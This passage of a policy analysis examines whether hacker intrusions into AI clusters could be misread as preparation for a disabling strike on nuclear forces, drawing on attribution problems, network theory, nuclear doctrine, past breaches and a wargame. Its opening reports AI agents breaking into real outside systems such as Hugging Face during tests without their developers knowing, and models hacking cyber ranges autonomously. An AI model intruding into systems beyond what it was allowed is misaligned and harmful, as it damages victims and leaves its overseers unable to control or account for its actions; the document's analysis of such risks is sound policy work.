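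The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described a break-in at a military or nuclear network. But the incidents show that a company's agents can break into a network without the company knowing, whereas the teenagers in 1998 knew what they had done. On July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese cloud provider during a crisis over Taiwan and Beijing asked Washington to explain, American officials could honestly deny any involvement, and the company might do the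 same. If Chinese officials later learned that the agents were American, they would have little reason to believe the next denial.

### Cheaper intrusions and more suspects

The common assumption among defenders that only a government could break into a well-protected network is becoming less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted way in, unlike earlier ranges. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help every time they completed a run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

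The attacks were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 in model usage. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping hackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. An ordinary customer could not count on the same results against a real AI cluster.

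Better hacking skills may not make these intruders harder to catch. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security testing company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 percent on evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If models become better at breaking in but no better at hiding, defenders will discover more intruders and have more chances to blame the wrong state.

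Hackers outside governments already use AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC said hackers were combining widely available tools with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. They were still exploiting familiar weaknesses. The tool attracting the most attention was Artex, which hackers had reportedly used to break into the European Commission. Because many groups can obtain Artex, finding it in an AI cluster would do little to identify the intruder.

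*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) lists states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders as possible culprits. These categories overlap because some governments protect or direct criminals, and some government hackers work for criminal groups on the side. Terrorists have historically had little technical skill, but capable AI could partly make up for this. They might also welcome a war that a bystander state would want to avoid, so Acton's reason for dismissing a deliberate provocation by China does not apply to them.

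A longer list of suspects should make officials less sure that their opponent is responsible. Suppose that in one week of a crisis, defenders find one intrusion by the opponent and one by somebody else. An official who blames the opponent for every intrusion is right half the time. If cheap AI increases the other groups' intrusions to nine and the opponent's stay at one, the official is right only 10 percent of the time. If the opponent's intrusions also rise to nine, the official is again right half the time. In both of these cases, the official makes nine false accusations in a week instead of one.

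How much changes will depend on who adopts AI fastest. The best models may stay mostly in the hands of states and large companies, at least for a while. AISI found that the best freely downloadable models were closer to the leading models in hacking ability than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months, but warned that they might take longer to match the most recent advances. Officials may also be slow to change their assumptions. When hackers reached the control plane of the Air Force's Cloud One platform in November 2026, early reports did not identify them, but a state would have been an easy guess.

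### Whether AI could shorten attribution

Investigators identify hackers by comparing their software, servers and habits with those in earlier cases, and by drawing on secret intelligence. Public accusations can take months. The American and British governments formally blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after its release, although their intelligence agencies had probably reached that conclusion sooner.

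AI could plausibly speed up the parts of this work that involve reading large amounts of data, such as searching network records or comparing a piece of malware with thousands of older samples. But some delays have other causes. In 1998, investigators had to collect records from universities and internet providers, and legal restrictions held up parts of the search. Martin also reports a warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

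The 2026 incidents suggest that attribution could be very quick when the company running a model looks for evidence. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and identified all three incidents by the next day. OpenAI could read what its agents wrote as they worked, including their plans and their messages to each other. OpenAI estimates that if its existing monitoring system, which reads this kind of text, had been running on the tests, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

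The victims had none of these records. Such records could help an outside investigator only if the hackers were using a model on an AI company's servers and the company recognized the activity and was willing to share what it knew. A company in the opposing country might not help, or might not be believed. Hackers who downloaded a model and ran it on their own computers would leave no record with any company. Those who bought access from an illegal reseller might leave a full record of the break-in under somebody else's name.

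Hackers can also plant false evidence. In 2018, Russian hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained clues pointing to North Korea. Kaspersky researchers found that one clue was forged, but only after close examination. AI could make such forgeries easier both to produce and to detect. An automated system that quickly matched the malware to North Korea would have given leaders a wrong answer with high confidence, at a time when they might not have waited for a second opinion.

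## When suspicion becomes fear of a disabling strike

Investigators might correctly conclude that a particular state's hackers are preparing an attack, yet have no reason to fear for their own country's nuclear forces. For example, American agencies accused China of using Volt Typhoon to prepare attacks on essential services, but they did not suggest that China was getting ready to disarm the United States.

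Before leaders feared a disabling strike, they would also have to believe that the hackers could reach systems the nuclear forces need to retaliate, and could keep those systems out of action long enough to matter. They would have to think that the adversary had other weapons ready to use while those systems were down. And they would have to expect the attack soon, because leaders who thought they had months could remove the hackers and repair the network.

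### Which states would fear what

Acton describes two ways interference with a nuclear command system could push a government toward nuclear use. One is crisis instability, the pressure to use nuclear weapons, or get them ready, for fear of losing them. A government that expects an enemy to destroy its missiles soon has a reason to disperse or fire them first, even if it is wrong about the enemy's plans. The other is misinterpreted warning, in which leaders expect their own forces to survive but take the interference as a sign that a nuclear attack is coming.

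Crisis instability fits China and Russia better, because both fear that the United States wants to be able to disarm them. They have some grounds for this fear, since the United States openly plans for "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by defeating the enemy's nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), this can mean destroying the weapons on the ground, intercepting them in the air or disabling them "non-kinetically", a term that could include cyberattacks. If Chinese officers found American spying software in their command network, they might conclude that the United States wanted at least the option of blocking a Chinese launch.

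The scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin, cited by Acton, found that Chinese analysts were acutely aware that hackers might get into China's nuclear command system. Russian experts have publicly disagreed with one another about the risk. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, argued that the command systems were so isolated and well protected that cyberattacks probably could not harm them, though they thought the radio links to warning satellites were more vulnerable. Another, Sergey Rogov, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats, because they might paralyze the whole command system. These views date from 2016 and 2017, before AI models could break into networks on their own.

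American leaders are more confident that their forces would survive, so misinterpreted warning better describes the risk for the United States. Acton adds a third pressure, the "damage-limitation window". If American leaders thought an enemy was about to attack their command system, they might fear losing their chance to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before launch. Acton does not believe the United States could disarm China or Russia, but political leaders might not know how poorly such an attack would work and might be reluctant to give up the option.

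The United States has most of the world's leading AI clusters, so it is the most likely victim of an intrusion, but it is also the country least afraid of being disarmed. A Chinese break-in at an American cluster could plausibly look like preparation for a nuclear attack only if the cluster helps with something China would want to disable first, such as missile warning. An American break-in at a Chinese cluster would alarm a government that is more afraid of being disarmed, but outsiders know very little about what Chinese clusters do for the armed forces.

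### Why a cyberattack could only buy time

Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best act as a "pause button" on a nuclear command system, and that a permanent shutdown is fanciful. Given enough time, a state could find ways to send launch orders without the damaged equipment, perhaps without electronics at all, and some states may have prepared such methods in advance. Nuclear-armed states also probably have several command systems that can partly replace one another, and a cyberattack would be unlikely to work equally well against all of them.

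An attacker would therefore need to use the pause for something else, such as a missile strike. If a cyberattack stopped all launch orders for two hours, the attacker's missiles could destroy silos, airfields and submarine ports before the victim could respond. Submarines already at sea would survive, and their crews could fire once orders reached them again. A state that kept most of its weapons on land would lose far more than one that kept many at sea.

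A frightened government can look at its adversary's other forces. If the bombers are at their usual bases and the submarines are in port, a large attack is less likely to be close, whatever the hackers are doing. This check is useful because it does not require understanding the malware.

This check is incomplete. Missiles in silos are always nearly ready, so a satellite might see nothing unusual until they were in the air. Submarines are built to hide. China and Russia also worry about American conventional missiles, which ships and aircraft carry even in peacetime. In a crisis, the adversary would probably be moving its forces anyway, so the check could make the intrusion look more threatening.

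### How the shape of a network affects the danger

Schneider's 2026 article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, offers a theory of which networks make nuclear use more likely. The theory draws on network science, which treats any network as a set of nodes (here sensors, command posts or data centers) and the links between them. A network of many small nodes with many routes between them, like the internet, keeps working after losing a large number of nodes. A network built around a few large hubs is more efficient and easier to control, but it can collapse when an attacker disables one or two of them.

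The theory also considers whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network, which gives four combinations:

- Shared network, few large hubs: this has the highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use. An enemy in a conventional war has good reason to attack a hub, and may not realize how much the nuclear forces depend on it.
- Separate nuclear network, few large hubs: this has the highest chance of deliberate nuclear use. An attacker who knows exactly what the hub does, and is confident of disabling it, may be tempted to strike first.
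- Shared network, many small nodes: this has the highest chance of accidental nuclear use. No node is worth much as a target, but the network is so complicated that an attack could have effects nobody expected.
- Separate nuclear network, many small nodes: this is the most resilient, but also the least efficient and the most expensive.

American missile warning once depended on a few satellites that were rarely used for conventional operations. Today many more sensors contribute, and most can support both missile warning and conventional operations, so disabling one would achieve little. By Schneider's reasoning, though, this change has also made very attractive targets of the few processing centers and cloud databases that collect the sensors' data.

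A cloud platform can fit two of these combinations at once. It consists of many data centers, and customers can keep copies of their data in several of them, so a bomb that hit one building would damage a small node. But administrators manage many of those data centers through one control plane, so an intruder there would be in a large hub. Military users who spread their data across several sites would gain protection from fires and missiles, but much less from a stolen administrator account.

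Schneider considers three ways to attack a hub. Hackers could cut off its power or cooling, but generators and manual controls should keep any disruption short. They could attack the cables and radio links that connect it to other sites, but they would often need to be physically close to them. Or they could alter the data inside it, which Schneider considers the most dangerous. Even small changes could lead staff to distrust all of the system's output, particularly if they don't understand how its algorithms work.

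Schneider does not test the four combinations against past cases. Doing so would be hard because no cyberattack is known to have disabled a state's nuclear command system. The theory is also about attacks, so it applies to spying in an AI cluster only if defenders mistake the spying for an attack.

### When losing an AI cluster would matter

A cluster that only trains models does nothing for nuclear forces on the day of a war. If a saboteur wrecked it, the armed forces would receive their next model late, but all of their missiles would still work.

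A cluster that runs finished models could matter more. Its loss would weaken nuclear forces if commanders used its results for decisions that take minutes or hours and had no quick substitute. For example, warning staff might use a model that combines satellite and radar data to determine whether missiles are on their way. The cluster would become critical if the staff could no longer do this without it. A model that summarizes intelligence reports would be less important, because analysts could read the reports themselves, though more slowly.

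A cluster could also become more important during a war. Schneider notes that AI can help warning staff keep track of events after some sensors have failed. Staff who barely needed a model in peacetime might depend on it after an enemy destroyed several satellites. An intrusion they would earlier have treated as a nuisance could then frighten them.

Another cluster might help the United States find an enemy's mobile missile launchers. Losing it would make damage limitation harder but would not stop American forces from retaliating, so the loss would not contribute to a disabling strike. Leaders who wanted to keep the option of damage limitation might still feel pressure to act before the hackers could shut the cluster down.

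Spies could also deprive commanders of a model without altering it. If warning staff learned that spies had been inside the cluster, they might switch the model off because they could no longer be sure its answers were reliable. The country would then lose part of its warning system, at least for a time, even though the spies had only copied files. National leaders who heard that "the warning model is down after a Chinese intrusion" might not learn that their own staff had turned it off.

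No publicly documented use of commercial AI makes a cluster this important to nuclear forces, so this is the weakest step between an intrusion and fear of a disabling strike, at least in the United States. That could change without any public announcement, because a government would have good reason to keep such a dependence secret.

### What governments have said about attacks on nuclear command

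Nuclear-armed states publish some of the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. These statements are partly meant to deter and do not bind a government in a war, but they show which attacks it wants others to regard as especially dangerous.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review warned that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces, their command and control, or its warning systems. The 2022 review dropped that list and reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" in defense of vital interests. It described nuclear weapons as a deterrent to nuclear attacks and to a narrow range of other very serious attacks. An attack on nuclear command could still qualify, but the review does not explicitly include it.

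The 2022 review is the most recent formal one. In 2026 the Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026) described it as still under way in October. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading the review, reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation and give the president more options for limited nuclear use in a regional war.

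These changes could affect the risk in opposite directions. The Arms Control Association argues that damage limitation gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can destroy theirs. If the United States really gave up damage limitation, Chinese officers would have less reason to see an intrusion as the start of a disarming attack. But the association opposes adding options for limited nuclear use because it thinks they would make nuclear war more likely. Those options could also make it easier to believe that an American cyber operation was the start of a limited nuclear strike.

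Russia's wording is more specific. Its *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, which President Vladimir Putin updated in November 2024, allows nuclear use if an enemy acts against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. This condition, which was also in the 2020 version, does not require a physical attack, so a cyberattack could meet it.

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The pledge makes no exception for attacks on China's command system. But Chinese strategists have debated whether conventional attacks on their nuclear forces should count as a nuclear first strike, and some American officials doubt that China would keep the promise in a desperate war.

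The Pentagon has also reported for several years that China is moving toward launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. This is compatible with China's no-first-use pledge if the warning is correct, but firing on a false warning would mean using nuclear weapons first by mistake. Launch on warning also makes a state more dependent on sensors, computers and fast communications, so its leaders have more reason to fear hackers in any of them.

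North Korea's wording is the broadest among these states. Schneider notes that its 2022 nuclear law allows a preemptive nuclear attack when a deadly strike on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". Its leaders could make that judgment before any attack had occurred.

| State | Main public statement | Attacks on nuclear command | Could it cover an AI cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
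| United States | 2022 posture review | No explicit mention as a reason for nuclear use; the 2018 review had one | Only after an extremely serious attack |
| Russia | 2024 *Basic Principles* | Covered if the loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Only if nuclear forces depended on the cluster |
| China | No-first-use pledge | No exception for them | No |
| North Korea | 2022 nuclear law | Covered if leaders think an attack is coming | Only if leaders counted it as an important strategic target |

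None of these statements mentions AI. An attack on a commercial cluster with no nuclear role could fit the American wording only if it caused harm on the scale of a national disaster. But the 2018 review listed attacks on civilian infrastructure alongside those on nuclear command, so an American president who wanted to threaten nuclear retaliation for the destruction of American data centers could have cited it. None of the four states' statements makes spying in itself a reason for nuclear use. They concern attacks or expected attacks, so a government would apply them to a spy in an AI cluster only if it had already mistaken the spying for an attack.

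### Fear of capabilities that nobody can see

Acton points out that a sophisticated cyberattack on a government's nuclear forces might remain hidden until leaders tried to launch their weapons and failed. Officials who believe an opponent is capable of such an attack can therefore fear one even when they find no intruder in their networks.

A search that finds nothing should reassure officers less if they think the hackers are more capable. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that hackers are attacking their command network, and a search finds nothing. If they think the hackers are limited enough that the search would detect nine attacks in ten, their estimate should fall to about 1 percent (0.01 / 0.91). If they think the hackers are capable enough that it would detect only one in ten, their estimate should fall only to about 9 percent (0.09 / 0.99).

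A false alarm about a hidden cyberattack can last much longer than one about missiles, which ends after half an hour when none have landed. Technicians can search for weeks without being able to prove that no intruder is there.

AI gives governments new reasons to suspect hidden capabilities. In September 2026, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He was worried about what the models could do, and did not claim that anyone had used either one against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

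A stronger reason came on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

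The announcement followed a confusing week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that on November 30 Anthropic described a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, and that outside cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

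The NSA's advice was for operators of national security systems. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications. They could store these and read them later if they learned to break the encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that researchers expect attacks to improve, although officials see no immediate threat.

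A Chinese or Russian officer responsible for nuclear communications would probably have found these reassurances incomplete. Encryption keeps messages secret, and related methods prove that an order came from its apparent sender. The officer would know that American companies had found new weaknesses and shared them with the American government, but not which algorithms were affected. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be serious for a few military networks. The officer might wonder whether American hackers could already read launch orders, or forge a message canceling one.

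There are good reasons to doubt that they could. The companies described cryptography that protects the internet, but armed forces can protect their most important messages with secret keys delivered by hand, and many mathematical advances do not affect that method. Anyone who broke the encryption would still need access to the communications. Neither company mentioned nuclear systems, and no government has publicly linked the discoveries to nuclear command or announced a change in its nuclear alert because of them. The episode shows how such a fear could begin, but there is no evidence that it has.

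Withholding the details was also reasonable. If the companies had published the affected algorithms and methods, foreign officers could have checked their own systems, but criminals could have used the same information to find systems to attack. Anthropic and OpenAI also noted that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China who used Chinese models to help find 63 weaknesses in technology meant to protect data against future computers. American officials therefore have to consider what Chinese laboratories might have found and kept secret.

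Discoveries like these also change what a break-in at an AI company could mean. Until recently, once officials established that hackers had only stolen files, they could usually stop worrying about their nuclear forces. But if the files described an unpublished way to break widely used encryption, the thieves might be able to use it against military communications within weeks. The two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A foreign government would still have a strong motive to steal the findings, even if it only wanted to know whether its own command system was safe. The victim would have more reason than before to fear the theft.

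### What frightened leaders would probably do first

A government that feared for its nuclear forces would have many options short of using them. If the intruder were in an AI cluster, the simplest options would be to disconnect the cluster from military networks, return to an older version of the model or stop using the model. These steps would not threaten anyone, and they would remove much of the danger if the cluster did matter to nuclear forces.

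Leaders who still felt unsafe might put some of their forces on alert. They could send more submarines to sea, prepare bombers for takeoff or move mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Each step would make a disabling strike harder. But the adversary would probably see some of this activity by satellite and, if it had only been spying, might conclude that its opponent was preparing to attack. It could then raise its own alert level, which would seem to confirm the leaders' original fear.

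A more dangerous response would be to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with national leaders. Delegating authority protects against an attack on communications, but a commander might mistake an ordinary failure for such an attack, or launch without permission. Acton especially worries that fear of hackers could lead a state to delegate authority to the relatively large number of junior officers who can give a launch order without electronic communications. During the Cold War, the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg found that military officers tended to take a communications blackout as a sign of attack. The United States no longer delegates launch authority, and blackouts are now much less likely.

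A state might also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of its weapons, for fear that hackers could exploit the locks. Schneider worries most about such measures in combination. When forces are on alert and commanders have authority to launch, even a minor cyber operation could cause an accident, because crews would have little time to tell whether a fault was a malfunction or the start of a war.

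In peacetime, leaders would have good reason not to take any of these steps over an intrusion into an AI cluster. They could wait for investigators and would see few signs that the adversary was preparing its other forces. In a crisis, they would have less time, more alarming news from their satellites, and perhaps forces already on alert for other reasons. An intrusion would add to the bad news and might affect the timing or size of a response they were already considering.

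Fear of hackers can still do harm in peacetime by causing lasting changes in how a state controls its weapons. A government that removed its electronic locks or delegated launch authority in a quiet year would probably still have those arrangements when its next crisis began.

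## What breaches, wargames and surveys show about the response

There is no known case of leaders misreading an intrusion into an AI cluster. The closest real evidence is how officials responded when they found hackers in military and nuclear-agency networks, and when they lost contact with nuclear missiles for no obvious reason. Researchers have also run wargames and surveyed the public to study how people respond to cyber threats.

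### The Cloud One breach

In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The breach is the closest public example of an intrusion that officials might misread, because the hackers reached the control plane and one of the platform's applications combines air-defense data from across North America. Cloud One is not an AI cluster, but runs scores of military applications, for work such as payroll, logistics and aircraft maintenance, on infrastructure from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

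Reuters' report, published by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), relies on five anonymous sources. Staff had found the intrusion within the previous month or so, while upgrading the platform. One source said the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote control. In theory the hackers could have checked the condition of military aircraft or tracked shipments of spare parts, but it was unclear whether they did. Reuters could not establish who they were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

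The air-defense application is the command system that NORAD, the air-defense and missile-warning command, began to adopt in 2023. It takes in hundreds of radar and other data feeds, according to DefenseScoop (2024). WADS, the Air National Guard unit that watches the western half of the country's airspace, describes it as a replacement for older command systems, so its users may have little to fall back on. It uses Cloud One's identity systems and passes data automatically between classified networks, according to *Air Force Cloud-Based Command and Control Takes Flight* by SAIC, the contractor that ran Cloud One until 2025. An official who knew only that unidentified hackers had reached the control plane would have had good reason to ask whether they could interfere with the radar picture.

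Reuters' sources described only technical measures. The Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One, blocked updates to the applications already there and removed some users' administrator rights. Blocking updates prevented staff from fixing a new batch of serious software flaws. Investigators also asked Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force, to assess the damage.

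A day later the Associated Press published a calmer account, carried by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). Its one anonymous source called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any mission-critical or classified system, and said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. The White House's National Security Council was still investigating.

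Both accounts can be true, since hackers can reach a control plane and do little with it. AP's source dated the break-in to early 2026. If that is right, the hackers had probably been inside for at least six months when staff found them. Neither account explains how officials established that the critical systems were safe, or what they feared before then. AP's reassurance came weeks after the discovery, when investigators had already had time to look.

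Neither account mentions any change in nuclear alert. Other break-ins that autumn may have made the breach less alarming. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) describes October attacks on hundreds of companies and institutions, including Burger King Japan. Hackers also raised the temperature of freezers at American military bases until the food spoiled. Officials who found one more intrusion during this wave had little reason to connect it with nuclear war. In a crisis with Russia or China, they might have seen the same wave as a coordinated attack.

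### Hackers at the nuclear weapons agency

Foreign hackers have broken into networks of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) at least twice. The first known case was part of the SolarWinds operation. *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported it on December 17, 2020.

Officials seem to have regarded the operation as spying from the start. Officials who spoke to Politico called it an extensive espionage operation against at least half a dozen agencies, in a report that Dissent reproduces in *Nuclear weapons agency breached amid massive cyber onslaught*. The Energy Department began notifying its congressional oversight committees the same day.

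The department ruled out a threat to the weapons because it had found the malware only on business networks, but this finding was provisional because the investigation was still under way. Staff had also disconnected all the software they knew to be vulnerable, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020). Meanwhile, DW reported that the government's own cybersecurity agency was warning of a "grave" risk to government and private networks, so leaders in a hurry could have believed either message.

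Some politicians reacted more strongly than the department did. Senator Dick Durbin called the hack "virtually a declaration of war". The government retaliated four months later, in April 2021, by imposing sanctions and expelling ten Russian diplomats. No public account mentions a nuclear alert.

The second case began on July 18, 2025, when hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to get into the agency's systems. According to Cyber Daily, the Energy Department's press secretary said the breach had affected only a small number of systems, partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud service. The flaw affected only copies of SharePoint that customers ran on their own servers.

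The main fear was that the hackers had taken nuclear secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quoted a source as saying that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. By the following Tuesday, Microsoft had named three Chinese groups that were using the flaw. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reported that hundreds of organizations were affected, so the hackers probably had not designed the campaign around nuclear weapons. The department restored its systems, and again there is no public sign of an alert.

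These cases are good evidence that the word "nuclear" in a victim's name is not enough to make officials fear a disabling strike. They are weaker evidence about nuclear command, because the NNSA plays no part in it. In both cases staff could also tell fairly quickly that the hackers were in office systems. If hackers broke into an AI cluster with some military customers, staff might not be able to tell so clearly what they had reached.

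### The 2010 missile outage

In the most alarming of these events, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, about a ninth of the country's land-based force, shortly before 2 a.m. on October 23, 2010. No hackers were involved. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* describes a lieutenant phoning a remote command center to say that he had no idea what was happening, then breaking off the call.

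The missiles belonged to one squadron with five underground launch control centers, each normally responsible for ten missiles. The centers took turns sending electronic queries to check each missile's condition. One center began transmitting at the wrong time, and the queries jammed the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the effect to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. The crews needed about 45 minutes to isolate the problem, then put all 50 missiles under a single center.

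Accounts differ on how seriously officials suspected hackers. The first press report, quoted in emptywheel's *We’ve Never Lost Complete Command and Control and Functionality of 50 ICBMs* (2010), called hacking almost impossible and wrongly blamed a power failure. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote in Gulf News' *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked* that officials had thought hackers might have got through the firewalls, and that the worry had reached the White House.

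The Air Force ruled out an attack by finding the fault, which Blair traces to an improperly installed circuit card. Engineers also recognized the pattern from similar failures at two other bases in the late 1990s. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that security forces also inspected all 50 launch sites with television cameras, which took several hours.

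Accounts differ on how dangerous the outage was. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), Blair says the crews could not have fired the missiles if the president had ordered it. Air Force officials said at the time of the outage that an airborne control center could have launched them. Both may be right, Blair about the underground crews and the Air Force about the force as a whole. The backup gave leaders less reason to panic, because they could still launch the missiles without the normal connection.

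After a briefing on the outage, President Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses in the government's own networks. Blair reports that investigators found some, including internet connections at the silos that hackers might have used to disable the missiles' guidance. The formal conclusions remain classified. No public account describes any forces going on alert because of the outage.

Acton worries that if a component failed during a crisis, operators would blame hackers. Here a component failed and some officials thought of hackers, but they waited for the engineers. It helped that nothing else was wrong. By the time the crews had isolated the fault, any missiles launched when the outage began would already have landed. During a confrontation with Russia, the officer on the phone might have been just as confused for 45 minutes while leaders were also watching bombers leave their bases.

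### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

Real events can't show how leaders would behave if they believed an enemy could block their nuclear launch orders during a war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this with a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six described themselves as nuclear experts.

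Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, in a dispute with an equally powerful nuclear-armed neighbor, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region and sent in forces. In the second, which 97 of the teams played, Other State invaded Our State, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario and chose from 16 types of action, including diplomacy, air attack, nuclear alert and nuclear attack.

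The organizers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a ready-made way to hack Other State's nuclear command system. A vulnerability was an intelligence report that Other State had a similar way into the team's own system. The two descriptions used nearly the same words, and both said that an attack would probably succeed and would stop nuclear launches for an unknown length of time.

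| | Exploit and vulnerability | Exploit only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario: teams | 30 | 27 | 30 | 28 |
| Nuclear alert | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Nuclear attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second scenario: teams | 26 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Cyberattack on enemy nuclear command | 92% | 82% | Just over 30% of these two groups together | |
| Nuclear attack | 11% | 21% | 0 | 0 |

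In the second scenario, teams with a vulnerability but no exploit were the least likely to put their forces on alert, and none of them used nuclear weapons. Nearly 90 percent of the teams with an exploit put their forces on alert, and every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. This is evidence against the idea that fear of hackers pushes governments toward nuclear war, because that fear should have made the teams with only a vulnerability the most dangerous.

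The percentages imply that only about eight teams used nuclear weapons. If having an exploit made no difference, there would be about a 0.4 percent chance that all eight were among the 50 teams that had one, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is probably real. The gap between 21 percent and 11 percent is about five teams versus three, which could easily be luck.

Most teams were willing to fight but restrained about nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 85 percent ordered air attacks. Players often wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war and return to the situation before the crisis. One player reported that colleagues had removed them as head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

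### Why confidence was more dangerous than fear

A government that doubts its own command system has reason to be cautious, because it might order a nuclear attack and find that the missiles do not launch. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. One player doubted whether the country's nuclear deterrent was still real.

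Players who suspected that Other State had already compromised the system had little reason to rush. Crisis instability requires leaders to believe instead that their weapons still work today but may not tomorrow. The theory could still be right about leaders who are sure they have a few hours left to use their weapons.

An exploit has the opposite effect, because it appears to give the attacker a period in which the enemy cannot retaliate. The enemy could find and repair the weakness at any time, so the attacker is under pressure to use the exploit soon. The attacker also has a reason to destroy missiles during that period. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on nuclear command, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

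Players also trusted the exploit more than the evidence justified. They had read the same warnings about the exploit and about their own weakness, but tended to believe that the exploit would work and that they could repair the weakness, although the organizers had told them its location was unknown. Nearly a third of the teams with no exploit wrote one into their second plan. Many players thought a cyberattack on nuclear command was less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert, but defense officials have said roughly the opposite about such attacks.

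For AI clusters, this means that some of the danger comes from the intruder's misjudgment rather than the defender's. Suppose hackers broke into a cluster to steal a model and found that they could tamper with software on its way to a military network. Their government might overestimate what it could do with this access and become bolder in a crisis, even if the defenders never noticed the intrusion.

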